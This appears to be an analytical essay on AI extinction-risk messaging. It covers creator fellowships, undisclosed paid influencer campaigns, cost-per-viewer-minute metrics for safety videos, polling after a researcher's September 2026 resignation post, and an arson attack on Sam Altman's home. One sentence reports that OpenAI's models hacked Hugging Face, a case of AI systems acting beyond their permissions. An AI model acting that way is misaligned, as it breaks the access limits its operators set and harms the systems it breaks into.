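Fernandez worried about turning the camp into indoctrination, and said he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against taking extinction seriously. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that made that argument. Creators who are hostile to the idea may not apply, or people who live with their hosts for a month may tend to adopt the hosts' views, but nobody surveyed the fellows before and after the camp.

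CJ the X, a video essayist and mentor at the camp, suspected that it could reach only people who already agreed with its founders unless it made a moral argument, such as that billionaires are evil (for the left) or that AI weakens traditional family values (for the right). The organizers left such arguments out because they didn't want a polarizing message. Nyhan's advice to keep partisan cues out of factual disputes supports that choice, but the videos probably get fewer views as a result, since hostile and partisan posts do well in feeds.

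### What the AI industry bought

Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, attacked Plz Don't Kill Us online as a "lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His venture capital firm, a16z, had recently finished an eight-week bootcamp for creators in San Francisco. He also has ties to Build American AI, a non-profit that paid influencers to promote the American AI industry.

Build American AI is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. The journalist Taylor Lorenz described its influencer campaign in WIRED after an agency, SM4, invited her to join. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, reprinted much of her article in a press release, *ICYMI* (2026). SM4 offered creators deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video about the threat of China's AI progress. An employee told Lorenz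 that the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important".

The sample script has a creator say that China might get personal data about her and her children and take jobs that belong in the United States. It ends, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The script is a fear appeal about a threat to the viewer's own family, but it has almost no efficacy component because it doesn't ask the viewer to do anything. That may suit its sponsor, since a campaign against new laws, unlike one for them, may need only enough doubt to keep legislators from acting.

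SM4 began with creators who made lifestyle and family videos for left-leaning women, and later looked for left-leaning political commentators, business figures and male lifestyle influencers. These audiences are the least likely to trust a message from Republican donors or AI executives, so the payer's name would have mattered to them. Two creators, Megan Linke and Uche Madson, labelled their Instagram posts as advertisements but did not name Build American AI. Madson told her 412,000 followers that it was important for the country to invest in American AI.

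The Tech Oversight Project says in its headline that OpenAI helped fund the network. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, connects Build American AI to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz. A company and its president are different donors, and Model Republic's description is safer.

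At Trazzi's advertising prices, a $5,000 video would need between 333,000 and a million views to match the cost per view of ordinary TikTok advertising. Build American AI may still have thought it good value, because the message came from someone the viewer had chosen to follow.

Model Republic, which belongs to a watchdog group critical of AI companies, also found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share articles, most of them favourable to the industry. The influencers took part in at least two dozen campaigns, and only three of the articles were cautious about AI. One post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, but most had no sign of payment. The evidence is indirect, because it relies on links in the posts that passed through a tracking address apparently used only by Urban Legend, an agency that pays creators for each click or action.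 Urban Legend declined to comment.

Undisclosed payment is common well beyond AI. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (October 2026) reported that 35% of the TikTok influencers in its undercover test agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing the payment.

The groups that warn about AI have been more open. ControlAI talks to reporters about its sponsorships, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's part in the camp is public. But Transformer doesn't report whether the fellows told viewers who was housing them. When its reporter asked about astroturfing, or making a paid campaign look like a spontaneous movement, a fellow called Camden accepted that the camp fitted "the technical definition".

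### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, two funders of AI safety projects, tried to work out which creators give donors the most for their money. In *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), named after an organization that ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, they proposed this measure:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

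They divide the result by the cost, including a fair wage for the creator's time.

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, won a Future of Life Institute contest and has had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, total viewing time was 507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 minutes. If the film cost $20,000, the amount of the contest's grand prize, each dollar bought about 228 viewer-minutes.

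The film's cost and the share of it that viewers watched are both guesses. Trazzi thinks the film may have cost less than $10,000, which would more than double the result. The assumption that viewers watch a third of a video comes from Abramovitch and Chen's conversations with creators. It fits 80,000 Hours' two videos, whose viewers watched 29% and 35% on average, but viewers of Trazzi's most popular podcasts averaged 12%. At 12%, the result would be 82 minutes per dollar.

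The other three terms are judgements:

- Audience quality is 1 for a randomly chosen human being, higher for people with more influence or talent, and possibly a billion if the only viewer is the US president.
- Fidelity is how well the video conveys an important message. The standard is the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. A video scores 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of his.
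- Alignment runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the message is the one the donor most wants people to hear and −1 if it is the opposite.

Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the world's average wage of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting a video through YouTube advertising would buy about 8. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement that cost $8 million and reached 120 million people would also buy about 8, or 24 if American viewers count three times as much as the average person. Of these benchmarks, only the figure of 24 is adjusted for quality, so the comparison overstates the channels' advantage to the extent that their quality scores exceed 1.

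The measure also subtracts a channel's income from its cost. Two channels that earn money were among the top performers, the podcast Cognitive Revolution and Species, where Spartz published the retitled "murder" video. Income shows that people want to watch, but subtracting it makes scores rise steeply as a channel nears profit. If two channels each spend $100,000 and get the same viewing, one that earns back $99,000 will score a hundred times as high as one that earns nothing. Abramovitch conceded that Cognitive Revolution "somewhat breaks" his formulas.

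### How the quality scores reverse a ranking

Miles's videos had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes at an estimated cost of $1 million, or 32 per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips had 4.15 million for about $26,000, or 160 per dollar. A donor who considered only watch time would choose Trazzi, whose clips got five times as many viewer-minutes per dollar. The table applies different quality scores to these totals.

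| Quality scores used | Miles, per dollar | Trazzi's TikTok, per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 160 |
| Abramovitch and Chen's (Miles 12, Trazzi 0.1) | 379 | 16 |
| Trazzi's score for his own clips (Miles 12, Trazzi 1) | 379 | 160 |
| The same, with Miles's audience scored 4 instead of 12 | 126 | 160 |

Under Abramovitch and Chen's scores, Miles is ahead by more than twenty to one. Trazzi is ahead again in the last row, which uses the 4 they gave the audience of Rational Animations, another channel that explains AI safety. Trazzi argued that a threefold gap between the two audiences was too large. He had a stake in the answer, but so does any creator who scores channels, and donors who don't make videos also have favourites.

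The numbers were also in dispute. Abramovitch and Chen first estimated from views that Trazzi's clips got 18 minutes of watch time per dollar, and Trazzi corrected this to 160. He then scored the clips' fidelity at 0.9, but halved that after another reader objected that people scrolling through TikTok don't pay much attention.

Miles's high score came from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name creators who cover AI safety, and everyone named Miles first. Four of the people he asked worked in AI safety, and he met most of the rest at a San Francisco workspace called Mox or at a local social evening. Three people told him they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

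That is good evidence that Miles recruits researchers, but not that he would be the best choice for a campaign to pass laws. Abramovitch said he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami. For a campaign to generate letters to Congress, the developer is at least as valuable, and he may well know his representative. The formula would therefore need different audience scores for each donor's goal, and might produce a different winner.

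Donors have already started using the simpler version of the number. Mox told potential supporters in *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* that each dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes, and called this "attention arbitrage". It planned to train fellows in any format that suited them, including TikTok, although Abramovitch and Chen had found that short videos did worse than videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Chen co-founded the Frame Fellowship, so he helped measure a kind of project he was about to run.

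### What watch time leaves out

Watch time is an imperfect measure of attention, and it doesn't measure belief or action. The formula counts every minute equally, but one commenter, Michael Dickens, pointed out that a person's hundredth minute on AI risk probably changes their mind less than their first. Abramovitch replied that nobody takes action because of a video that lasts a few seconds, but a book that takes 1,000 minutes to read can change someone's career. Both could be right, since the first minutes may do most to make people aware of a danger and later ones may do more to make a few of them act.

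Advertising can also inflate the total. Trazzi said that some podcasts in the ranking had bought views this way, and that a video with 20,000 views and 50 likes was a sign of it, because ordinary videos get at least twenty times as many likes. If nearly all of a channel's views are bought, its score mostly reflects what YouTube charges for advertising. Abramovitch answered that the channel gets no unfair advantage because its costs include the advertising. That is true only if people who saw a video as an advertisement watched it as attentively as people who chose it.

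80,000 Hours has unusually good data on its own videos but still can't say what they are worth. Its first video, about AI 2027, got far more than the 15,000 to 50,000 views the organization had expected. Including staff time, an hour of viewing cost an excellent $0.11 for that video (about 545 minutes per dollar) and $0.39 for the one about Musk's chatbot (about 154 minutes per dollar), also an excellent price.

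But the team valued an hour of viewing at somewhere between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Viewing worth one hour of reading would then have cost between $0.33 and $33 for the first video, and between $1.17 and $117 for the second. Even the least favourable value was acceptable by the organization's standards, because its other work is expensive. Getting more hours per dollar does little to reduce the uncertainty about what an hour is worth. That uncertainty is a factor of 100, whereas the two videos' prices differ by a factor of less than four.

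Trazzi proposed counting people's actions instead. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025), he compared two videos made with ControlAI. The "17-Second Trick" video about emailing politicians, by a small channel called Siliconversations, led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email per 40 views. The Rational Animations video had 1.4 million views but, as Trazzi understood from people at both organizations, led to far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one per 700 views.

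The Rational Animations video would very probably rank higher by watch time, but the Siliconversations video certainly led to more emails. Trazzi attributes this to the smaller video's sole purpose being to get viewers to send emails, and to its presenter repeatedly returning to that request. Its viewers may also have been more committed before they clicked. Trazzi suggests replacing watch time in the formula with the share of viewers who do what the video asks.

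Responses are a better measure for a campaign meant to produce letters, but creators can game them too. Anyone whose funding depended on the number of responses would have a reason to ask for less effort, such as a prewritten email instead of a meeting with a legislator, or a petition signature instead of a prewritten email. They would also have a reason to promise too much, as in the title about the 17-second trick. Urban Legend already pays for clicks and actions, and the influencers who apparently worked for it seldom told their followers that they were being paid.

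Trazzi himself thought that counting immediate responses might be short-sighted, since a video can be the first step towards a career change that takes years. To address this and related problems, he added factors for whether a video meets a neglected need and how original it is. Both make sense, but with five subjective scores in the formula, a user can get almost any ranking they want.

A donor could avoid much of this scoring by running an experiment. A campaign could pay to promote a video in randomly chosen congressional districts, then compare how many emails representatives receive in those districts and in the others. The difference would show how many emails the promotion produced, without anyone having to judge the value of an hour of viewing. To learn whether the promotion also changed opinions, the campaign would need to survey people in both sets of districts, and again some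 months later.

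## The resignation post of September 2026 and the reaction to it

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew far more views than any of the sponsored videos. It had 104 million by the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so the figure includes repeat views and views by people who scrolled past.

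Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. His warning gained credibility on 9 September, when Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with it. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade was above 10%, and he said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems.

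The Wall Street Journal covered the resignation within hours, and the BBC, CBS and the Guardian followed. On 12 September Coxon told the BBC that some of his colleagues had looked at rural property. That day Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk each endorsed, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A senior safety researcher had said there was no plan, and the only private precaution mentioned was rural property. In Witte's terms, the public heard about an enormous threat and very little about efficacy.

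### Why this warning spread

Others had given similar warnings when they left AI companies. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in two days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) argues that the public had changed more than the argument had.

By September many Americans disliked the AI industry for reasons unrelated to extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% said it was not a good thing to build data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about electricity prices. In tracking polls, opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so Sharma's post came slightly too early to benefit from this shift. OpenAI's models had also hacked Hugging Face that summer, and in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter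 asking the government to support ways of pacing development.

The wording may have mattered too. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but in the line he quotes, Leike complains that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Coxon wrote about "our lives", which includes readers among the victims. Sharma's "the world is in peril" was dire but vague. Nobody has tested whether these differences mattered. Hubinger's support doesn't explain the first burst of attention very well, since Coxon's post already had over 100 million views on the day he replied. It probably did more to keep the story in the news.

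The post may also have spread by luck. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it to others who do the same. A small accident of timing can start one. Cascades spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. If luck explains the post's reach, a campaigner who copied it word for word might get only a few thousand views.

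### The same questions, before and after

The post reached many people who had never chosen to watch a video about AI risk, so it is a rough test of how mass alarm affects opinion. There was no control group, and the nearest substitute is a question that a pollster asked in the same words before and after 8 September.

The share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the four days to 20 September, according to *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). The rise could be due to chance, because the September poll had a margin of error of three points, and a change between two polls of that size has to exceed about four points before chance is unlikely to explain it.

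The second comparison shows no rise. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the figure at 53% in late September. Gallup (2026) also found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose before the post, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026. On these measures, opinion of AI had worsened before the public had heard of Coxon.

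Someone can come to fear extinction while still expecting AI to be useful at work, so these questions could miss the effect that matters most. Polls about extinction itself are harder to compare. In October 2025, 53% of the 1,770 adults in a Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a Politico poll on 13–15 September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of it. SmarterArticles concludes that the September news "did move the numbers", but the two polls asked different questions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a far lower figure from a third poll, taken between the two.

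| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 (SmarterArticles) | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 (Jain) | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 (SmarterArticles) | At least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

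Belief in extinction could not plausibly have halved by June and then more than doubled by September, so differences in wording and sampling must account for much of the change. The Politico figure also depends on counting the 26% who chose "moderate" along with the 37% who chose "significant" or "almost certain". Counting only the 37% would turn a ten-point rise since October 2025 into a sixteen-point fall.

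Since 2023, YouGov has also asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. At first, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Concern thus fell in the year and a half after the first major wave of warnings, which included the one-sentence statement on extinction. This is a reason to expect some of any rise in 2026 to fade as well.

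Whether any rise lasted into November is unknown. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), published on 16 November, collects recent surveys based on random samples, but the latest of them ended on 13 October.

Even a clear rise in November would not prove that the post caused it, because in the same weeks the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump dismissed the danger. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about the companies' calls for slower development and more oversight, but that question was not about Coxon.

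### Worry, priority and support for rules

In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2% who did both. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, so they were barely more likely than other voters to treat AI as a top issue.

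Fatalists would answer this way because they see little point in voting on a disaster they think no politician can stop. So would people who ticked "likely" without thinking much about it. The poll doesn't distinguish between these groups, and it predates the post. SmarterArticles points out that AI was not among the 16 worries in a Gallup survey from March, but Gallup chose the list, so respondents could not have picked AI.

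In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. People who had given up would probably be less interested in safety standards, although neither pollster measured fatalism directly.

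Support for regulation also predated the post. The share of respondents who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Coxon's warning reached people who mostly agreed with its political conclusion, so the post is unlikely to have created much of that support.

### Democrats and Republicans

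Until recently, concern about AI hardly differed by party. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported that in June 2025, half of each party felt more concerned than excited. In a study that October, Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern.

A gap has since opened. Roser gives Pew's figures for June 2026, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the extinction question in 2023 and 2026. Two polls taken in the weeks after the post suggest different conclusions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers how serious people think AI's risks are, and *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters whether they put safety or innovation first.

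| Question | Date | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| The same question (Roser) | June 2026 | 56% | 49% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 2023 | 42% | 45% |
| The same question (YouGov) | 2026 | 61% | 44% |
| AI's risks are "very serious" (YouGov) | 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
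| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 15–16 September 2026 | 80% | 73% |

Opinion on AI risk has therefore polarized over how alarmed to be, but not over the broad aim. Large majorities of both parties put safety first, but Democrats are much more likely to call the risks very serious. On the extinction question, the gap widened because liberals became more worried. Conservatives' level of worry did not change, so there was no backfire.

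The partisan gap predated the post. Pew had found it by June 2026, and in a YouGov poll earlier that year Democrats were nine points more likely than Republicans to fear that some technology would end the human race. The gap may have widened after the post because of what leaders said. When asked about extinction on 11 September, Trump said he had no concerns about it and was concerned about losing the AI race. He later called the fears a hoax. But Senator Ted Cruz, another Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and 42% of Republican likely voters weren't sure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI. Many of them had not yet adopted a party line on the subject.

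### The hostile reactions

Many commentators, on both the left and the right, attacked the warning. An objection that would still apply if someone else had delivered the message expresses disagreement, while one that would not expresses distrust of the messenger. Reactance would instead appear as anger at being pressured or at losing a freedom.

In the Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that talk of extinction lets companies avoid addressing harms that people already suffer. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But she says her argument holds whatever the executives believe, which makes it an ordinary disagreement about priorities, combined with a good deal of distrust. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence that such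 talk doesn't distract individual readers, but they don't show the same for legislators with limited time.

In the Fortune article *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a technology able to end civilization must also sound able to answer emails. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. He accepts that the risks can be real, and says a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, goes further and treats the predictions as baseless hype. She notes that Coxon had reportedly spent at most a few months at Anthropic.

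The suspicion that these warnings are meant to raise share prices reflects distrust of the messenger, since nobody would suspect a retired academic of it. It fits Amodei better than Coxon, who had given up his job. Lennard also mentions that AI stocks had recently fallen, which is not what advertising would be expected to do. The suspicion is still widespread. Only about half of respondents to the Politico poll thought the AI leaders issuing warnings believed them, and 74% in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in those leaders. A campaign that relies on executives as its witnesses should expect this objection from much of its audience.

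Philip Ball's criticism in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* sounds similar, but his argument is different. He complains that journalists assumed the people who build AI must know best whether it will destroy humanity, and he is equally unimpressed by older warnings from people outside the industry, including Stephen Hawking. He questions what counts as expertise, which is ordinary disagreement, and campaigners could answer him by explaining the reasons for the prediction instead of citing the predictor's job.

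On the right, Dragu (2026) asked in the New American article *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* whether the alarm was an excuse for global control. Of all the objections, this comes closest to reactance because it concerns a loss of freedom, but it still doesn't fit Brehm's description well. Coxon wasn't telling readers how to behave, and a reader who has always opposed international authority would object to an AI treaty without feeling any anger at the post. The objection matters most to groups that want a worldwide ban, since an enforceable ban does require some international control.

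Ten months before the post, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that donors had funded with more than $1 billion. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that, as evidence, he compared China, where 83% of people thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, with the United States, where 39% did. The two countries differ in many ways besides AI donations, so the comparison doesn't show that donations caused the distrust. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement behind many of the donations, replied that most people fear job loss and cheating, not the dangers the donors warn about.

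Sacks also distrusts the messenger, but his charge contradicts the sales-pitch theory. He thinks wealthy outsiders spread fear to restrain the industry, while Serazio and Tenbarge think the industry gains from spreading it. Both sides can point to real money and interests, but neither has shown that those interests caused the public's worry.

These are the views of professional commentators, and nobody surveyed ordinary readers for reactance after the post. On the extinction question, 44% of conservatives expressed concern in 2026, compared with 45% three years earlier, so there is no sign that the warnings made them less concerned.

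### What people did about it

Politicians acted quickly, though not always in response to Coxon. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar formally unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, but they had announced it on 3 September, five days before the post. Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence. Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September. A month after the post, most voters still thought neither his administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

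It is much less clear whether the public did anything. SmarterArticles says that "nothing happened". It says its most exact measure is a march of about 300 people past AI companies' offices in London, which the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. But the march was on 28 February, more than six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people responded to him.

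Signatures and letters would be better evidence, because people can sign or write on the day they read the news. ControlAI already counts the messages its supporters send to legislators. If it published weekly totals for August through October, they would show whether the most widely seen warning about AI led more people to write, and for how many weeks.

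## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home and harm to listeners

Five months before Coxon's post, an attack on Sam Altman's home started an argument about whether warnings of extinction can lead to violence. Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at the house in San Francisco, setting fire to a gate but injuring nobody. Soon afterwards, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where security staff said he had threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside.

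### The charges and the writings

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that covers incendiary devices. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, said in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) announced further state charges.

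He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and is presumed innocent. In July, a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not requesting it at the time. Maxwell reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) that police were also looking for a woman who might have helped him.

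Moreno-Gama was carrying a three-part document when police arrested him, according to an affidavit by FBI agent Alexis Villalobos in the *Criminal Complaint* (2026). In the first part he apparently wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to commit such crimes. The second part, on the danger AI poses to humanity, was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman. Villalobos included only what was needed to justify an arrest, so the affidavit doesn't explain how the writer went from believing in extinction to deciding to kill.

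A Substack account in the suspect's name discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, although the FBI had not finished its work on the account when reporters asked about it. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quotes Discord messages in which he called the course of AI development "a race to the grave" and later wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." KRDO reports that he had also talked to the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

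If he wrote these messages, he believed that the danger was enormous and that he could still do something about it. Witte's model would predict action from someone with both beliefs, but it doesn't predict whether the action will be lawful.

### Who blamed whom

A week after the attack, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He criticized both the people he called doomers and those who promise that everyone will soon be painting watercolours at the beach, as Angelo reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (2026). Altman suggested that a critical New Yorker article about him, published a few days before the attack, might have contributed to it, and called the article "incendiary".

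Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, went further than Lehane and called the attack "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But the book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone whichever company built it. Killing the head of one company wouldn't prevent that, because its rivals would carry on. A reader could still draw a violent conclusion from the book, even though its argument doesn't support one.

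Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, made a more careful case. She read Moreno-Gama's Discord posts and concluded that warnings about existential risk had shaped his long radicalization. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) quotes both her and Krishnan.

Groups that warn about AI quickly condemned the attack, and the Future of Life Institute published *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) the same day. PauseAI and Stop AI, a separate group, both said that the suspect had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Critics pointed out that he had used PauseAI's public Discord server. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he joined the server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, but attended no events and took part in no campaigns.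 None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they thought was ambiguous.

PauseAI also argued that movements like its own make violence less likely because they give frightened people something to do, such as protests and petitions. It said that without a movement, these people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. This case doesn't clearly support or refute that argument. Moreno-Gama had access to a peaceful movement for two years, and his lawyer said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures (Newsday, 2026). That didn't prevent the attack, if he committed it. But he never took part in anything PauseAI organized, so he hardly tried the alternative.

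Others replied that the AI companies had spread the same warnings. Gizmodo noted that AI executives had told Congress how dangerous their technology was while selling it to the government. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. This record weakens Lehane's position as a critic but doesn't refute his criticism, because a warning from an executive could inspire violence as easily as one from a campaigner.

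Wright thinks no one is morally responsible for violence they didn't mean to encourage, but he thinks it is still worth asking which kinds of speech make violence more likely. He names another possible cause, the impression that rich people have blocked the ordinary political routes. His example is the $50 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave to the political fund Leading the Future. Wright sees no reason to treat Yudkowsky's arguments as a more important cause than that impression. The public evidence gives a small reason to do so, since the suspect's document has a section on extinction and the affidavit mentions no complaint about political donations.

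One attack can't show whether warnings about AI catastrophe make such attacks more common. If one attack happens in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from about one attack in 40 years to more than five a year. Warnings could have doubled the rate or had no effect on it, and nobody could tell from this case. Millions of people have watched videos about AI catastrophe without attacking anyone, which shows that the risk per viewer is tiny, but not that it is zero. A message seen by 100 million people can do serious harm even if it leads only one of them to violence.

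Warnings might also affect whom a person attacks but not whether they become violent. A man in a mental health crisis might have fixed on some other enemy if he had never heard of AI risk. People can also attack supporters of AI without believing that it will cause human extinction. Shortly before the attack on Altman, someone shot at the home of an Indiana councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a sign reading "no data centers".

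### Do alarming messages raise support for violence?

Researchers seem not to have tested whether warnings about AI extinction make people more willing to support violence. The nearest experiments are about political language. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), Nathan Kalmoe showed people political messages with or without mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a goal. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. That fits the worry that AI warnings could push a few people towards violence even if they are harmless to almost everyone.

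However, Kalmoe measured what people said in a survey, and very few people who express support for violence ever commit any. Such surveys also exaggerate support, according to Sean Westwood and colleagues (2022), partly because inattentive respondents tick answers at random. Angelo quotes several social media comments that praised the attack on Altman, but these are worse evidence than surveys, because people who were horrified by the attack had less reason to comment.

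The most relevant research on why activists turn to violence is *Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (2011), in which Nicole Tausch and colleagues surveyed German students who opposed tuition fees and Muslims in India and Britain. People who thought their group could change things by political means were more willing to take part in ordinary protest and less supportive of extreme action, including violence. Contempt for opponents was associated with support for extreme action, and anger mainly with ordinary protest. These are correlations, and people who already favour violence may dismiss politics for that reason. But they give some support to the view, shared by PauseAI and Wright, that people are more dangerous when they see no peaceful way to succeed.

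Climate campaigns provide a rough real-world test of whether warnings of catastrophe lead to violence. Hundreds of millions of people have heard that climate change could destroy civilization, and groups such as Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil have broken the law to get attention, mostly by blocking roads and damaging property. Attacks on people have been very rare. This is reassuring, but those groups train their members in non-violence, so the rarity of attacks may reflect their discipline more than the effect of their warnings.

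Most experiments on radical climate activism instead measure how it affects the public. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found that radical tactics by one group can increase support for a more moderate group with the same aims. They tested disruptive protest, so their finding is no reason to expect an attempted murder to help moderate AI campaigners.

### Distress, fatalism and abandoned plans

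Warnings about AI may lead far more people to become anxious, lose hope or give up on plans for a future they don't expect to see than to commit violence. Distress is a feeling, fatalism is a belief and inaction is a behaviour, and a person can have any of them without the others. For example, someone who loses sleep worrying about superintelligence may still write to a legislator, and a fatalist may not feel distressed.

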